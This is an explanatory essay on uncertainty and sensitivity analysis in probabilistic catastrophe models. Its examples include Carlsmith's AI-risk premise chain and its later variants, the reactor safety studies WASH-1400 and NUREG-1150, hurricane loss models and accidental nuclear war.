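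*Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) points out that when a model has both interactions and correlations, Shapley effects allocate the two together instead of separating them. A chain has no interactions on the log scale, so this limitation applies only if the analyst works with the probability itself.

An analyst who knows why two factors are correlated can often avoid these rules. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 comes from one unanswered question. If she builds both factors from that common source plus separate variation, as in the earthquake example, all the inputs are independent and she can use ordinary log-variance shares. The shared question accounts for 73% of the log-variance, the wide factor's own variation for 11%, and the correlated narrow factor's own variation for 1%. This is more useful than any division between the two factors,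 because she learns which question to investigate.

### What to change and what to learn

The factor that causes most of the spread may not be the best one to act on. The frequency of large earthquakes, for example, may cause most of the spread, but nobody can reduce it. If engineers know precisely that an operator misses a certain alarm one time in five, that factor adds nothing to the spread, but halving it would still halve the risk.

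*Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988) recommended software for reactor studies that calculates separate measures of an event's importance. "Risk reduction" is how far the total risk would fall if the event's probability were zero, and an engineer might use it to choose which part to improve. "Risk increase" is how far the total risk would rise if the event were certain, which could help the engineer choose which part to keep well maintained. "Uncertainty importance" is the standard deviation of the event's probability multiplied by the rate at which the total risk changes with that probability, and it might be used to decide where to collect more data.

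These measures are less informative for a single chain than for a reactor model with many routes to an accident. Setting any of Carlsmith's six premises to zero reduces the 5.1% product to zero, so risk reduction can't distinguish between them. Risk increase can, because the product would rise to 12.8% if his third premise were certain but only to 5.4% if his last were. Uncertainty importance for a chain is the product multiplied by c, so it ranks independent factors in the same order as their first-order Sobol indices.

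None of these measures reflects the decision that the analysis is for. When that decision depends on whether the risk is above some threshold, as it often does, an analyst can use Monte Carlo filtering, one of the global methods that Kozlova and Yeomans describe. The analyst sorts the draws by whether they fall above or below the threshold and compares the inputs in the two groups. With a threshold of 2%, a given factor in the two-value chain is 0.9 in 86% of the draws above the threshold and 46% of those below.

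Value of information measures how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew a factor before choosing. To calculate it, the analyst finds the best choice for each possible value of the factor, averages the expected results of those choices, and subtracts the expected result of the best choice available now.

Suppose the two-value chain gives the probability of an accident that would cost a company $100 million, and the company can prevent it for $2 million. With a probability of 1.56%, the expected loss is $1.56 million, so prevention costs more than it saves. Now suppose the company could first learn one factor. If the factor is 0.9, the expected loss rises to $2.81 million, and the company should pay for prevention, which saves an expected $0.81 million. If it is 0.1, the company should do nothing. Learning the factor has an even chance of saving the company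 $0.81 million, so it is worth about $406,000.

If prevention costs $3 million instead, the same information is worth nothing, because the company wouldn't pay for prevention in either case. The factor's Sobol indices and log-variance share don't change.

At the higher price, learning two factors is still worth about $516,000, even though learning either one alone is worth nothing. There is a 1 in 4 chance that both are 0.9, in which case the expected loss is $5.06 million and prevention saves $2.06 million. An analyst who valued the factors separately would wrongly conclude that no research was worth paying for.

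These figures are upper limits because they apply to a study that reveals a factor's exact value, and most studies only narrow the range. Cost also matters, since the widest factor in a chain may be too expensive to settle, while a narrow factor correlated with it may be easy to measure. In the five-factor chain, learning the narrow factor with the 0.8 correlation would remove 66% of the log-variance, compared with 84% for the wide one, so studying the narrow factor could easily be the better use of money.

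## How much depends on the model's structure

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which steps the model should have, which paths lead to the outcome, and how one step affects another. Ranking the inputs can't reveal a mistake in this structure, because every draw in a simulation uses the same one.

Drouin and colleagues mention analysts who don't know whether a reactor system would need one pump or two in an emergency. Suppose the system has two pumps, and each independently fails 1% of the time. If one pump is enough, the system fails in 0.01% of emergencies. If both are needed, it fails in 1.99%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that one was enough would have to raise each pump's failure probability from 1% to 14% to get the right answer, and few distributions around 1% have much weight at that value.

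### The same numbers in different structures

Carlsmith's six percentages can also give very different answers, depending on the structure around them.

| Structure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 5.1% |
| Two separate routes, each as likely as his | 10.0% |
| Ten separate routes, each as likely as his | 41% |
| Ten routes that share his first two premises | 34% |
| His chain, with three chances at the fifth premise | 10.1% |

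Adding a second, equally likely and independent route nearly doubles the result, to 1 − (1 − 0.051)², or about 10%. To get the same increase without adding a route, Carlsmith would have to raise the probability of his third premise from 40% to almost 80%. Routes that share steps add less. If every route requires that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to use them, the result cannot exceed 52%, the probability that both premises hold, however many routes are added.

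Extra routes raise the median proportionally more than the mean. Adding a second, independent chain of the same kind to the two-value chain raises the mean from 1.6% to 3.1%, but it raises the median ninefold, from 0.073% to 0.66%, because the total is now tiny only if both routes are improbable. So a claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends heavily on there being only one route.

The last row of the table concerns the number of attempts. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise covers everything that might happen by 2070. If someone instead took it as the chance that any one dangerous incident ends in disempowerment, and expected three independent incidents, they would replace it with 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

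The number of steps in a model often affects the result of a simulation, even though the chain rule holds however finely one divides an argument. For example, a small probability with a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 has an error factor of about 5. If an analyst splits that step into four and gives each part a standard deviation of 1, the error factor of the product rises to 27, and its mean rises from 1.6 to 7.4 times its median. To keep the total spread unchanged, she would have to give each part a standard deviation of 0.5, but someone estimating the four parts from scratch has no particular reason to arrive at that figure.

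The effect of adjusting the probabilities also depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires every step to happen. Two analysts might both start with a 50% risk of catastrophe. The first thinks catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 89% chance given the ones before. The second thinks survival requires six steps with those same chances. If both decide that 89% is overconfident and lower it to 80%, the first analyst's risk falls to 26% and the second's rises to 74%. The results differ because the two models make different claims about the world. Restating either model in terms of the opposite outcome would not change its risk estimate.

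### Adding time to Carlsmith's chain

In 2023, Froolow returned to Carlsmith's argument in an entry for the same Open Philanthropy contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. He complained that people working on AI risk had put great effort into the numbers and very little into the structure. Carlsmith's was the only published structural model he could find.

He objected that the chain ignores the order of events. An AI system can't destroy humanity if a nuclear war has already done so, or if researchers have already found a way to make AI safe. He therefore turned the chain into a race between AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe. Each step has a duration as well as a probability. The computer works out when each outcome would occur, records which comes first, and repeats this thousands of times.

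Froolow took the durations from his 2022 survey and fixed every probability at its mean, so that only the structure could change the result. Changing the structure lowered the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule, rose, so the chance of a good outcome increased by less than three percentage points.

The fall comes from the dates respondents gave. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always arrive slightly too late, but about a fifth of respondents put the solution first. Including dates also let Froolow estimate the effect of delay. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in his model.

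There are two reasons to doubt the size of the reduction. First, respondents who estimated the chance of disempowerment may already have allowed for someone solving alignment in time, in which case the race subtracts that possibility twice. Second, Froolow drew the dates at random from the survey. If he paired one person's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment, he lost the connection between each person's two answers. If every respondent expected the solution five years after the catastrophe, but their dates varied by many decades, mixing their answers would still put the solution first almost half the time.

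Froolow did not claim that his model was better in general. It treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, and it assumes that time limits progress, when money or expertise might matter more. Carlsmith's chain is less detailed and doesn't need these assumptions. A fall of a third is also small compared with the effect of choosing a different average, which lowered the result of Froolow's survey from 18.7% to 1.6%.

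### Outside evidence and rival structures

Also in 2023, people from Lumina built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in their modelling software, Analytica. It was part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which aimed to map disagreements about AI risk in explicit models. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy paid to comment on Carlsmith's report.

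The model's builders report a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but they also fit a distribution to the answers for each premise, and the resulting curve has half its probability below 1%. That doesn't mean there is an even chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, as the builders claim, because they drew the six factors independently and so mixed different reviewers' answers. The curve also leaves out some of the strongest disagreement. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown at all, so they have no overall figure and their doubts about the structure don't widen the curve.

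When the model's builders widened the distributions around Carlsmith's own numbers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. They rightly called the fall in risk an illusion, since the probability of a single event is the mean. They added that more uncertainty would raise the median risk in a model where survival needs several successes.

Researchers disagree about which of these structures fits AI. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that catastrophe is the default, because many groups are building AI, any of them could cause a disaster, and many things have to go right to prevent one. Others reply that humanity survived earlier dangers by muddling through, without having to meet a fixed list of conditions. The MTAIR team thought modellers should be uncertain about which structure is right and discussed building a second chain for survival, but the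 model contains only Carlsmith's chain.

It does add arguments from outside the chain. The builders discuss five: the analogy with one species displacing another, the record of past predictions of doom, the prior improbability of living in the most important century, the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and how often supposedly transformative technologies turn out to be so. Users bear these in mind while entering two broader estimates of how much risk the outside views imply, rather than scoring each argument separately. The program then takes a weighted average of the results from the chain and the outside views. If the chain gives 9% and the outside views give 1%, the average is 7% when the chain gets three times the weight, and 5% when the weights are equal.

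The weights are as subjective as any probability in the chain. Participants in a workshop on the model favoured equal weights, which would give the outside views more weight than the model's default did. Double counting is again a danger, because a person who distrusts forecasts of doom may already have lowered all six of her probabilities for that reason.

Some workshop participants also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural step towards a takeover by quiet manipulation and economic pressure. Several wanted to split the third premise into two questions: whether anyone would build a misaligned system, and how hard it would be to build an aligned one. Both kinds of system could exist in the same world, and the aligned ones might then help with defence. Nobody has put numbers on these changes, so it isn't clear which way they would move the result. The percentages in both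 2023 models are based on opinions from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Separate teams and the same plant

A modeller who varies her own model will probably explore only the alternatives that occur to her. Another way to measure structural uncertainty is to give several teams the same problem and compare their answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of such exercises in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and the modelling of accident sequences. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the human-error exercise, in which fifteen teams from eleven countries took part.

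Later exercises covered chemical plants. The aims of one benchmark, on an ammonia store, included finding the origin and size of the uncertainties, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. A second ammonia exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same plant, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries.

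The teams differed greatly on how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. Yet those that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest. Teams that ranked accidents without probabilities could reach completely different conclusions. This gives users of probabilistic models a reason to trust the ranking of the risks more than their estimated size.

Lauridsen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the analysts' choices. Teams used different failure databases, broke the plant down in different ways, chose different physical models, and left different things out. National regulations and professional backgrounds also influenced them. Even the same computer program can give significantly different results when different analysts use it. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about questions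 that nobody can answer.

Real assessments might well differ more than those in ASSURANCE, where the teams had the same documents, visited the plant together, and agreed on common assumptions. The organisers left out a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. They also invented a denser population near the plant, because estimates of harm are much less certain at long distances and would have widened the spread of results.

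The most worrying result comes from an early exercise on system reliability, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite. Each team reported a range of error significantly narrower than the range of the teams' point estimates, so each team's range understated the overall uncertainty.

In a hypothetical case, each team reports a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 3, but the teams' medians vary with an error factor of 10. Variances add on the logarithmic scale, so someone with no reason to prefer any team should use an error factor of about 13. The mean would then be 3.3 times the median, compared with 1.25 times for a single team. Running more draws of one team's model would not show this extra uncertainty.

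Such differences can affect what people are allowed to build near chemical plants. *Implications of the uncertainties present in risk assessment* uses the ASSURANCE results to examine these land-use decisions. Some planners consider only how far the harm from an accident could reach, so they depend on the estimates of harm, which varied a great deal. Others also consider how likely the accident is, so they depend on the frequencies as well, which the teams also disagreed about.

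### The chance that the argument is wrong

Agreement between teams would not be enough either, since they could all make the same mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is really conditional on the calculation being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

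Suppose a report calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the reported risk. Almost all of your probability of catastrophe comes from the case in which the argument is flawed.

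In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the designers of a US hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Because their calculation lacked this path, no probability distribution around the paths it included would have covered the error.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, all of which must be adequate. The probability that the whole argument is sound is therefore also a product of conditional probabilities. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance, then the chance that at least one of them is flawed is about 1.2%.

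Longer arguments have more places for errors. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

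### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

The main objection is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw, or the risk if there is one. Small changes in these guesses matter a great deal. With a calculated risk of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Chance of a serious flaw | Risk of catastrophe if flawed | Overall risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
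| 10% | 1% | 1,001 |

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on the first number. Only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but the rate would be an estimated 0.1–1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a finding that 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong.

These rates are a poor guide to the second number, because most errors are harmless. The 11% were mostly rounding and copying mistakes. Both numbers must therefore be based on the same definition of a flaw. If 10% of arguments contain some error, and the risk given an error is 0.1%, the extra risk is one in 10,000. The result is the same if 0.1% of arguments contain a disastrous error and the risk in those cases is 10%. Someone who combines the 10% chance of any error with the 10% risk from a disastrous one gets 1%, which is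 100 times too high.

The collider's own safety case had a flaw that did not raise the risk. It relied partly on cosmic rays not having destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that no one would have been alive to observe any other outcome. After correcting the argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

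*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) has a general reply to the complaint about guesswork. It compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and points out that risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgements. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the choice when doing nothing is one of the options. That argument is a good reason to make the guesses, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The formula is more useful for rejecting one in a million as the final answer than for replacing it with one in 10,000.

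Another objection is that a flaw in the model could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but a calculated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. For larger probabilities, correcting for a possible flaw can move the estimate either way. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's structure is wrong, and the risk in that case is anywhere from 1% to 30%, his 5.1% becomes a figure between 3.9% and 12.6%. A correction is more likely to raise a very low result from a long chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, gave a 0.4% probability of transformative AGI by 2043. A 10% chance that their framework is wrong, with a 10% probability of AGI in that case, would raise it to 1.4%.

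Critics also say that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They accept that their own argument may be wrong. In their main example, their method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

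### Using more than one model

A second argument can reduce the risk from a possible flaw in the first, provided the two are independent. Suppose two arguments each show that the risk is one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed in one case in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe in those cases is 1%, the overall risk is about two in a million, compared with 101 in a million with one argument. If a flaw in the first makes it 10% likely that the second is flawed too, the overall risk is about 11 in a million.

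The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was layered in this way. Physicists argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. Any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and there would already be evidence of charged ones from cosmic rays. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think the report should settle the question.

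When models disagree and only one can be right, an analyst can take the arithmetic mean of their estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. Three equally credible models that give 0.5%, 5% and 25% average 10.2%, and the highest estimate contributes 82% of that. Reducing that model's weight from a third to a sixth, and splitting the rest equally between the other two, lowers the average to 6.5%. So most of the effort should go into deciding how credible the model with the highest estimate is. Averaging also doesn't account for structures that nobody has built.

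Drouin and colleagues report that reactor analysts seldom average the results of different models, although a major study of American reactors and the standard method for earthquake hazards both did. Analysts usually choose one model, then check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. If a regulator would reject a plant above 1%, for example, models giving 5% and 25% lead to the same decision, but a credible model giving 0.5% could change it. Reporting the results side by side shows this, while a single average of the three, 10.2%, would hide it.

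For some questions, the NRC allows analysts to use a consensus model without considering alternatives. Such a model must have a published basis, have passed peer review and be widely used. This saves work and makes different plants easier to compare, but wide agreement does little to rule out a shared mistake. Biologists, for example, counted 48 human chromosomes for more than thirty years before someone corrected the number to 46.

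Bounding avoids the need for weights. An analyst can leave out a missing path after showing that it adds little risk even under pessimistic assumptions. The flawed-argument formula also gives a bound. Since the risk given a flaw can't exceed 100%, the total can't exceed the calculated risk plus the chance of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses this reasoning to tell courts that the ceiling on the Large Hadron Collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is wrong. That ceiling is correct, but a 1% chance of a flaw puts it at about 1%, and the best estimate could be thousands of times lower.

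A bound also covers only paths someone has thought of. Drouin and colleagues use the term completeness uncertainty for whatever a model leaves out. Some omissions are known, such as earthquakes in a model that covers only internal faults, and others are unknown. Analysts can add the known omissions to the model or bound them. For the unknown ones, the NRC relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring the plant after a change.

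## What applied catastrophe models have done and found

Reactor engineers, insurers, and researchers studying nuclear war and AI misuse have multiplied uncertain probabilities to estimate losses they could not measure directly. Their models use similar arithmetic but differ greatly in the data behind them and in whether anyone can check the results.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first major attempt to calculate how often a nuclear power plant would have a severe accident. A 1957 government study had estimated only how bad a large accident could be, because experts then thought it impossible to say how likely one was.

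WASH-1400 used event trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path to a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, is a probability chain. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the first fault by the probability that each system fails, given what has already failed. Those probabilities come from fault trees. Adding the frequencies of the paths gives the total frequency of core melts.

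The study gave nearly every input a lognormal distribution. Its median estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an error factor of 5 either way, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. Some readers mistook the median for the mean. If the result is lognormal with that error factor, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000.

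Before WASH-1400, safety work had concentrated on the rupture of a large coolant pipe. The study found that small breaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that should make the reactor shut down) contributed more to the risk. In one of the two reactors it examined, the largest contributor was a problem with a check valve. Operators of similar plants had dealt with this problem by 1978.

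### The Lewis committee

In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of WASH-1400, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They thought the factor of 5 was too small but had no time to work out a better one.

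Their sharpest criticism was of how the study handled common-cause failures. Shutting down a boiling-water reactor quickly requires moving control rods into the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, and WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. That probability is one in a trillion if the rods fail independently, but one in a million if one failure in a hundred disables all three. The study used the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion.

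Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". If the two models are equally credible, the law of total probability gives the arithmetic mean of their estimates, one in 2 million, which is 500 times the study's figure. The study's figure, a geometric mean, is so much lower because one of the two estimates is one in a trillion, a bound the committee thought absurdly low.

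The error was much smaller for the shutdown system as a whole. NRC staff had found one case of a shutdown system out of action in 659 reactor-years, or 1.5 per thousand reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks. The chance that the system is out of action when needed is then 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000, which is four or five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

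The study also overestimated risk by not accounting for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also "smoothed" the probabilities of different sizes of radioactive release by adding 10% of each neighbouring category's probability. This would make a category with a probability of one in 10 million eleven times as likely if it were next to one with a probability of one in 100,000. However, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

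The factor of 5 also left out differences between reactors. The study examined two in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. The boiling-water reactor it examined had an automatic pump trip that made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many other reactors had no such device.

Lewis and colleagues were less concerned about the lognormal distributions. Some fitted the data badly, but the group doubted that any was wrong by more than a factor of two or three. They also defended using expert judgement for single steps, as long as the experts had experience of the kind of event in question.

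The industry's reply partly supported the critics of the Reactor Safety Study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low, but that its error bars were most likely too small by a factor of 13. An EPRI report was less critical of the error bars. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), an article comparing the study with operating experience, EPRI concluded that they were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". The NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, as WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out.

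### Three Mile Island and NUREG-1150

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A transient shut the reactor down, and a relief valve stuck open, letting coolant escape as if through a small pipe break. The operators misunderstood what was happening. WASH-1400 had ranked all three kinds of problem as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect those findings.

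The accident couldn't confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, but it supported the study's ranking of the dangers. Two official inquiries then urged the NRC to make more use of probabilistic methods. The General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, counted at least 18 further plant studies by 1983. In one case a utility discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, and quickly fixed the problem. The auditors still advised the NRC not to use the final risk figures as the main basis for its decisions. The NRC's own draft guide, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (1984), warned against the tendency to take point estimates "as a given".

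NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400, covered five American plants. The NRC substantially rewrote the first draft, and two separate panels reviewed the second, from 1989. NUREG-1150 relied on formal panels of experts where data were lacking, and on Latin hypercube sampling, which Bohn and colleagues had also recommended for a study of the LaSalle plant in Illinois.

To make 100 draws with this method, the computer divides each input's distribution into 100 equally likely slices, takes one value from each slice, and pairs the values for different inputs at random. Ordinary random sampling would leave about 37 of each input's 100 slices empty. The method guarantees good coverage only for each input separately. With 20 draws from the two-value chain, each factor would be 0.9 exactly ten times, but at least 69% of runs would miss the case in which all six are high.

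Bohn and colleagues also recommended sampling between rival assumptions. If engineers disagree about whether a pump would survive without cooling, the pump can survive in some simulation draws and fail in the others, in proportion to the experts' confidence. This method accounts for some structural uncertainty, but only among alternatives that somebody has listed.

The final version of NUREG-1150, published in 1990, covered both plants that WASH-1400 had studied. For faults starting inside the plant, the mean frequency of core damage was about 4 per 100,000 reactor-years at Surry in Virginia, with a 90% range from about 0.7 to 13. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it was about 0.45, with a range from 0.035 to 1.3. The top of the range is about 19 times the bottom for Surry and 37 times for Peach Bottom, compared with 25 times in WASH-1400. So the new ranges were not clearly wider than the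 old ones, although better data could justify some narrowing.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, large American power reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts. Experience could therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 100, which is 200 times the study's median. One committee member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the true rate was well below the limit set by experience.

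In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis (2014) compared the industry's models with a record that was longer by then.

| Core damage in the United States | Mean per 100,000 reactor-years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Record: one accident in 3,839 reactor-years | 26 | 1.4 to 78 (90% range) |
| Models of 61 reactors | 4.7 | 0.35 to 13 (between reactors) |

The observed accident rate is 5.5 times the models' average, but a single accident is weak evidence that the true rate differs from that average. At the models' average rate, the expected number of accidents in 3,839 reactor-years is 0.18, and the chance of at least one is about 17%. Exactly one accident is only 2.4 times as likely at the observed rate, which fits the record best, as at the models' average rate.

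With so few accidents, the result also depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. The range that Apostolakis gives matches an exponential distribution with a mean of one accident per 3,839 reactor-years, or 26 per 100,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, would raise the mean to 39 per 100,000. Starting assumptions matter even more for large early releases of radioactivity, because no American reactor had had one. His statistical estimate for these was still 2.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, compared with 0.4 in the models.

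A fleet would need about 64,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 4.7 per 100,000 reactor-years. That would take 100 reactors about 640 years.

Apostolakis rejects the comparison for a different reason. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that the reactors are exchangeable, meaning that an accident at any one of them is equally informative about the next. He gives the example of an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. Dividing failures by missions gives a rate of one in five whether the first mission failed or the fifth. But four successes since a failure suggest that someone may have fixed the problem, while a failure on the latest flight suggests that the problem is still there. Similarly, dividing four assassinations by 211 years gives American presidents an annual risk of 1.9%, which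 nobody would use for a president today.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements for equipment, training and emergency planning. Apostolakis concludes that the accident provides little information about how often current reactors will have accidents, and that regulators should use its lessons rather than an accident rate calculated from it.

He is right that the pooled rate is a poor estimate for a particular modern plant. But the average is still valid for a fleet of differing plants, because the expected number of accidents is the sum of the plants' separate rates. Changes over time are a more serious problem. Yet if the reforms after every accident made that accident irrelevant, no accident could ever count as evidence against the models. It would be fairer to give past accidents less weight without ignoring them, and to check whether the models of the time had included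 the path that the accident took.

Dependence between failures makes it hard even to count accidents. In 2011, three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down after the same tsunami. An analyst would count three events when estimating how often operating reactors melt down, but only one when estimating how often sites have disasters. Treating the three meltdowns as independent would make the estimated rate look far more certain than it is. After Fukushima, the NRC began to require plants to consider accidents at several reactors at once.

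### Hurricane losses

Hurricane models simulate each storm as a chain of steps. The computer randomly draws the number of hurricanes that reach land in a year and each one's path, central pressure, size and forward speed. It then calculates the wind speed at each insured building, converts that into damage, and applies the terms of the policy. Insurers run tens of thousands of simulated years to estimate the average annual loss, which they use to set premiums, and the rare large losses, which they must be able to survive.

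Ronald Iman, who devised the method of reordering draws to correlate them with Conover, worked with Mark Johnson and Tom Schroeder to apply reactor techniques to catastrophe models. In two 2002 papers on hurricane effects, they used Latin hypercube sampling to vary the storm inputs together. They analysed separately how strongly the result responds to a change in an input and how much of the result's uncertainty that input causes. Florida's commission on hurricane loss models has since asked modellers for both kinds of analysis.

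Wind speed matters so much because damage rises steeply with it. If damage rose with the sixth power of wind speed, for example, a 10% stronger wind would cause 77% more damage. Relying on a single estimate of wind speed also makes the damage estimate too low. With the same sixth-power relationship, if wind speed had a lognormal distribution with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.1, the mean damage would be 20% higher than the damage at the median wind speed.

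Modellers also have to account for correlations between inputs. The most intense hurricanes tend to have their strongest winds closer to the centre, so drawing intensity and size independently would produce too many storms that are both very intense and very large, which would exaggerate the worst losses.

The correlation between buildings is even more important. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. It expects an average of 100 claims a year whether or not the claims are correlated. If they were independent, the total would rarely exceed 130. If claims arose only from a storm that damaged every house, there would be 10,000 claims in about one year out of 100 and none in the rest. Real portfolios are somewhere in between, and an insurer that spreads its policies along a coast moves closer to independence.

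Insurers can check part of the model after every storm by comparing its predicted damage with their claims. They can't check the rarest losses this way. American hurricane records go back to 1851, but a loss with a 1 in 250 chance each year has about an even chance of never happening in 175 years. As with Three Mile Island, the old records also may not reflect current risk, because the climate is changing and there are many more buildings on the coast now.

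### Inadvertent nuclear war

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled one way in which the United States and Russia could start a nuclear war by accident: one of them mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. The model combines fault trees with a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at some average rate. In simplified form, it is

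annual rate = false alarms per year × P(alarm looks real to leaders) × P(leaders launch, given that it does).

Public records of American false alarms from the late 1970s and early 1980s provide some evidence on the first two factors. The last is mostly a matter of judgement, because leaders have never launched. The simulated annual probability therefore ranged from a few hundredths of one per cent to several per cent.

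Near misses leave much uncertainty about the probability that a serious alarm leads to a launch. Suppose five alarms have been serious enough to reach a leader, and none led to a launch. An analyst who began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now have a mean of 14% and a 90% range from 0.9% to 39%. The top of that range is more than 40 times the bottom, and this probability is only one of the factors being multiplied. Another analyst might reasonably start with more weight on low values and get a much lower mean from the same five alarms.

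A crisis can affect several factors at once. Suppose the two countries are in a crisis 10% of the time. False alarms occur 2 times a year in a crisis and 0.5 times a year otherwise, and the chance that one leads to war is 1% in a crisis and 0.01% otherwise. Averaging the alarm rate and the chance of war per alarm over time, then multiplying them, gives a risk of war of 0.07% a year. Calculating the risk separately for crisis and non-crisis periods, then adding the results, gives 0.2%, nearly three times as much. Almost all of that risk comes from the crises, so an analyst could learn more by studying them than by refining an estimate of the average false-alarm rate.

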